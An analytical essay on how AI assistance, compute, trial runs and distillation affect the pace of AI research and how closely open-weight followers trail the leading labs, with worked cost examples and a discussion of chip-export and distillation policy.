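METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 at Anthropic, where AI already does much of the research. It examined internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

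The estimated acceleration depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that different analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

If the estimate is about right, Anthropic got considerably more progress from AI-assisted research without scaling up its training runs any faster than before. That is evidence against the idea that progress depends only on the size of the largest run. But it doesn't show that researchers can replace experiments, because the compute used for experiments is separate from training compute. Anthropic's R&D and internal compute cost about five times as much in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. Even with σ at zero, research can speed up if labour and experiments grow together.

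Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling the pace would then take about 3.5 times as much effective labour if R&D compute stayed fixed, but only twice as much if R&D compute also doubled. Allowing for growth in R&D compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

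The growth in R&D compute may explain less than that, since only growth beyond the earlier trend can explain an acceleration. Anthropic's total spending on compute had already grown about fourfold a year between 2023 and 2025, so a fivefold rise is not a dramatic change. But these are dollar figures for different categories of spending, and they don't show how many FLOP went into experiments. Tadepalli's formula also sets σ at exactly 1, so it can estimate how much each input contributed but cannot test whether compute is a hard bottleneck.

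The speed-ups that Anthropic's staff reported don't give a reliable estimate of σ. In informal polls in October, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. If research labour had grown 12-fold with fixed compute, Tadepalli's formula would give almost four times the pace, while the production function with equal weights and a σ of 0.5 would give about 1.8 times, much closer to what METR measured. But METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, and compute was not fixed. The timing doesn't match either, because METR measured progress over a whole year, whereas staff had reported only about half as large a gain a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

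METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. Infobae reports that METR was not confident of this and changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redactions include METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so outsiders can't examine METR's reasons.

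## What costly trial runs mean for competition

The first company to train at a new scale pays for expensive trial runs to find out what works there. Competitors may learn the results without running their own trials, so the runs protect the company's lead only to the extent that the results stay inside the company.

### What a follower saves

Suppose a leading developer spends ten units on a model, one on the final run and nine on finding the recipe. OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 was split roughly this way, although some of the compute outside final runs went to things other than finding recipes. A follower that learns the recipe still has to pay for its own final run and for checking that the recipe works with its chips, data and software. If the checks cost 1.5 units, the follower gets the same model for 2.5 units, a quarter of the leader's cost. Denain and Wu also conclude that a competitor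 who knows what works could pay a fraction of the original cost, but they don't estimate the fraction.

Now both companies want a model trained with ten times the compute, so the final run costs ten units. If finding and checking the recipe costs no more than before, the leader pays 19 units and the follower 11.5. If all the experiments have to grow tenfold as well, the leader pays 100 and the follower 25. If the leader also keeps its results secret, the follower has to pay 100 too.

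Most followers also have less to spend. Suppose this one always has a tenth of the leader's budget, and both budgets grow fourfold a year. (OpenAI's computing power grew about that fast in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).) The follower has to wait until its yearly budget covers the cost of the model:

delay in years = log(10/s) / log(4)

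where s is the leader's cost divided by the follower's.

| Model | Leader's cost | Follower's cost | Follower's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, recipe known | 10 | 2.5 | 8 months |
| Ten times larger, search costs no more than before | 19 | 11.5 | 16 months |
| Ten times larger, search repeated, results spread | 100 | 25 | 8 months |
| Ten times larger, search repeated, results secret | 100 | 100 | 20 months |

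Cheap trial runs hurt a follower with little money. Most of the budget then goes into the final run, so the follower saves little by skipping the trials, and a tenth of the money buys about a tenth of the training. Expensive trials help the follower if the results leak, because it can then skip the trials itself. Distillation complicates this because it can make the final run cheaper.

### How far followers trail now

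The best-documented followers are the developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) checked when a publicly available closed model first matched each major open model's score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, was already at 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

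Other general measures give similar gaps. Epoch AI used its own capabilities index to put the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, got 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

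The gap between open and closed models is larger in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking and defence. The best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That put it between two OpenAI models from March and April, which scored 157 and 162. The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

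The gap also depends on whether developers could have seen the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on nine public tests but eight to ten months on eight private ones. Followers may be tuning their models to the public tests, so Raschka's three months probably underestimates how far behind they are in ordinary use. Raschka also notes that leading companies have private models that may have reached the same scores earlier.

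These gaps are only limited evidence about trial costs. They are much shorter than the 20 months in the example, so followers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can't be repeating the whole search at full cost. But an eight-month delay could mean that trials are expensive and their results spread. It could also mean that trials are cheap and distillation cuts the cost of the final run to a third, which gives the same delay in the example.

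The timing of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that Moonshot did not simply wait for Fable 5.1 and copy it. Moonshot published the model's weights in November, only 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out. A new pretraining run can easily take three months, so Moonshot had probably settled most of its recipe before Fable 5.1's release. It could still have used outputs from Anthropic's models in post-training, which can be much quicker.

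### Three ways to make up for less compute

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI asked how developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute could stay competitive. They can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or distil the leaders' models. The essay judges each approach mainly by whether it helps poorer companies more than richer ones. For example, a new method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged.

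A company with few chips has good reason to invent methods that save compute, and it can take more risks because a failed run costs it less. DeepSeek has produced several widely used methods this way. But richer companies can run more experiments, and they benefit more from methods whose gains grow with scale. They also pay more, with junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI therefore expects the richer companies to innovate faster, and points out that OpenAI and Google developed transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

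That list is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote that these inventions may not have needed much compute, and that the transformer's original experiments were tiny by today's standards. OpenAI and Google also employed many of the best researchers at the time, which could explain the list equally well.

Copying can be quick. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar program in about seven months with little public information. The copy scored 80% on one measure of accuracy, against 90% for the original, and used roughly half the compute. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Epoch AI had heard that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after o1's announcement, though this is hearsay.

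Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that copying can offset a tenfold gap. A company that learned a rival's whole recipe on the day of release would still have to train its own model, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. Leaders also copy from followers, especially those that publish. Researchers who change jobs carry ideas in both directions, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral and from universities to the richest companies. The essay cites a study in which a firm's market value rose by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology did 10% more research. This effect is sizeable but hard to convert into an equivalent amount of compute.

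Epoch AI also argues that copying has not spared MiniMax and Z.ai the cost of research, since they still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. This is true, but much of that research may be meant to improve on what they copied.

Distillation is the route that most clearly favours the follower, and it takes surprisingly little data. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and says that MiniMax alone collected more than 13 million exchanges. If each contained about 10,000 tokens, as the researcher Nathan Lambert has suggested, MiniMax would have collected about 130 billion tokens, more than thirty times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1.

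How much compute distillation saves is uncertain. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%. A distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. Epoch AI bases its guess of a several-fold saving on evidence like this. A follower must still build the software and practice problems for its own reinforcement learning, and a leader can prevent others from distilling its best models by keeping them private.

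Epoch AI concluded in April that the three routes together probably do not make up for a tenfold difference in compute, though it did not rule out that they could.

### Was Epoch AI right?

The later gap figures allow a rough check. If a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget is only a given number of months behind, rearranging the delay formula gives the saving it must have made. Part of that saving comes from methods that improve for everyone while the follower waits, so the last column assumes that such methods also cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third of its previous level each year.

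| Delay | Saving needed | Saving needed if methods also improve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.1 times | 5.4 times |
| 7 months | 4.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 10 months | 3.1 times | 1.3 times |

So followers seem to save a factor of between 1.3 and 7, which agrees with Epoch AI's judgement that they save a lot but less than the full factor of ten. This check depends on uncertain assumptions, because nobody outside the companies knows whether the compute gap was still tenfold at the end of 2026, and some open-weight developers, such as Amazon, are not short of compute.

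Individual models give a more direct comparison. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Its speculative estimate for GPT-5, released almost six months earlier, is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about eleven times as much. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the capabilities index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Moonshot therefore made up for a roughly tenfold difference in training compute, but only by releasing its model later, when OpenAI had already released GPT-5.2, which scored 154.

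A company that fails to make up for a tenfold gap in compute can still be only a few months behind, so Epoch AI's conclusion is less bad for followers than it sounds. Whether the lag matters depends on how much progress happens in those months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put Kimi K3 about six months behind the leaders in July. The lag was shorter than before, but he thought more progress now happened each month.

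### Newcomers with plenty of money

Some followers have at least as much money as the leaders but less experience at the frontier. If money were enough, they should catch up quickly.

Elon Musk's company xAI started in 2023 with researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and built some of the world's largest computing clusters. Its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, scored 147 on Epoch AI's index, level with the best models from OpenAI and Google at the time. So a company with enough money and experienced staff could reach the frontier in about two years.

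But xAI seems to have used a great deal of compute to get there. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, almost eight times its estimate for GPT-5, which came out a month later and did better. It is also 86 times the estimate for Kimi K2.5, which matched Grok 4 half a year later. Even if these estimates are off by a factor of three, Grok 4 was an inefficient model. The reason may be xAI's short record at the frontier, since a company that hasn't found the best recipe can compensate with a bigger run. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. Apparently Anthropic could make better use of the chips than xAI, or at least was willing to pay more than xAI expected to earn with them.

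Meta had both money and experience. It had trained the Llama 3 models successfully, but it later reportedly discussed abandoning the largest Llama 4 model. In 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set up a new laboratory and offered leading researchers enormous pay. The laboratory's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, which Anthropic and OpenAI had first reached two months earlier.

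Meta's recovery seems to show that hiring helped, because the company already had chips and years of training experience when Llama 4 disappointed, and its new researchers brought know-how from other companies. However, Meta moved much more of its compute to frontier models at about the same time, so hiring alone doesn't explain the recovery.

Amazon is the most recent case. Its Nova 2 models, released in December 2025, were cheap but trailed the leading models, according to The Decoder's *Amazon's Nova 2 undercuts OpenAI and Google on price*. Amazon then went quiet because it needed "some time to retool", senior vice president Peter DeSantis said in Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026). A year after Nova 2, it released Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token. Ron Diamant, a vice president in Amazon's chip division,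 said it took about six months to develop, according to UA.News' *Amazon releases 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model Ergo*.

Six months is fast, but Amazon could build on what it had learned from Nova, and Ergo is still about half a year behind the leaders. *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* (Shivam, 2026) reported that Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on Amazon's own software engineering test but lost to newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Raschka's index, which doesn't depend on Amazon's testing, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months ahead of Ergo. Amazon designs its own AI chips and supplies Anthropic with hundreds of thousands of them, so a lack of chips probably didn't hold Amazon back.

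### A small team with a large model

Moonshot, which has about 300 employees, released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Days earlier, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese developers were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reported that early assessments put K3 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but behind the best American models. SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, then said that a small, very talented team with strong research had made up for much of the compute shortage.

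Distillation probably helped, but experts doubt that it explains most of K3's performance. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain the results. Mowshowitz also saw it as only part of the explanation and gave much of the credit to the model's size. He judged Moonshot closer to the leaders in post-training than in pretraining, as one would expect of a company that can imitate the leaders' outputs but has fewer chips.

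K3 is weaker evidence that trial runs are cheap than that compute matters less than people thought, which it is often cited as proving. Moonshot has not said how many tokens or chips it used for K3. If it used 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did for Kimi K2, K3's 104 billion active parameters would have required about 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as K2. Using ten times K2's compute would have required about 48 trillion tokens. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, the final run would have cost about $22 million in the first case and $67 million in the second.

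Even if Moonshot spent nine times as much on everything else, as OpenAI did in 2024, the total would have been between $220 million and $670 million. According to *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (Chen, 2026), the company was seeking $2 billion from investors, and its backers include Alibaba and Tencent. Moonshot could therefore have paid for a full programme of trials. It is poor only compared with OpenAI, which planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

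Moonshot had also trained a trillion-parameter model a year earlier and learned in a mid-sized trial how to keep Muon stable. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) reports in *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* that changes to K3's recipe made training nearly 2.5 times as efficient. If that figure is right, Moonshot could match a competitor that used the old recipe and nearly 2.5 times the compute. Wallstreetcn also argues that there is now a reusable recipe for training at this size, since Alibaba previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter model within days and Moonshot's technical report explains how K3 works. The next company to train such a model should need fewer trials.

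Money, staff and experience are hard to separate, because every company that came close to the frontier had some of each, and four cases are too few to rank them. But Amazon and xAI had far more money than Moonshot and got less out of it. Experienced people seem to reduce the compute a company needs, whether it hires them, as Meta did, or trains model after model with the same team, as Moonshot did. A company also needs some minimum amount of money, probably hundreds of millions of dollars for a model like K3.

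### Few leaders or many competitors

If trials are expensive, only a few companies can afford to go first. Discoveries that bring larger gains at larger scale add to their advantage, since the richest company benefits most from each one. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued in 2024 that economies of scale could make this market more concentrated.

Computing power may be becoming concentrated in a few companies. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's supply tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. This is a naive illustration rather than a forecast. The leaders can also use their best models to speed up their own research before anyone else can use them, which could widen the gap even if their share of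 compute stopped growing.

However, spillovers let many companies stay close behind. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, counts only four substantial providers of closed models but calls competition among open ones brutal. Customers who can wait a few months for an open model get similar abilities at a much lower price, and can run it on their own machines if they have enough chips.

In the example, the leader spent 7.5 units more than the follower on the first model. If an equally good open model appears after three months and pushes prices down to the follower's costs, the leader has to earn back an extra 2.5 units a month before then. With a seven-month lead, it needs only about 1.1 extra units a month. The leader can avoid this price pressure by releasing a better model before the follower catches up, but then it also has to pay for the next search. If leads become too short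 for leaders to recover their research spending, they may do less research or keep their best models to themselves.

So far, customers have paid to use the leading models. Closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, between May and September 2025. By August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models there were open, according to Tom's Hardware. These figures cover different periods, and OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market, but cheap models can be used heavily without bringing in much revenue.

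The two readings are therefore compatible. If trials are expensive but their results leak, a few companies would lead, many would follow a few months behind, and the leaders would earn most of any profit before the others caught up. If the results stayed secret, competition would suffer more because the followers would drop out.

### Limits on chips and distillation

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. In the example, halving a follower's budget adds six months to its delay, whether trials are large or small. The size of trials has more effect on whether the follower could ever take the lead. If useful discoveries require near-frontier experiments, a company with few chips can follow but will rarely find something the leaders have missed. If small experiments are enough, it might find a better method and overtake them despite the restrictions.

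Chinese companies can get around the restrictions by renting chips outside China, Patel points out. The restrictions may also have encouraged these companies to release their models openly. The Decoder reports that Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks they do so partly because they lack the chips to serve many customers themselves. If he is right, a policy meant to slow Chinese developers has helped give everyone else free access to their models.

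The effect of limiting distillation depends much more on how much compute trials take. Suppose distillation cuts the follower's ten-unit final run to a third but doesn't help with trials. If trials take 1.5 units, banning distillation raises the follower's total from 4.8 to 11.5 units and adds seven or eight months. If trials take 15 units, the total rises only from 18.3 to 25, which adds less than three months. A ban therefore slows followers most when trials take little compute. When trials take a lot, a leader gains more by guarding its research results, for instance by publishing less and keeping its staff.

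A ban would also be hard to enforce. A company could collect 800,000 examples, the number DeepSeek used for R1, by requesting only 800 through each of a thousand accounts. Leading developers could offer their best models only to selected customers, but they would lose revenue they need for research. A company cut off from closed models could still distil an open model a few months older.

Governments can also restrict who uses a follower's models. In November 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended restricting new uses of Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure and national security systems unless independent evaluators have checked the safeguards, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026). Under such a rule, customers who can't choose the better Chinese model would turn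 to American developers like Amazon, and their spending would help pay for Amazon's trial runs while it is still behind. The rule wouldn't make it harder for Moonshot to train its next model.
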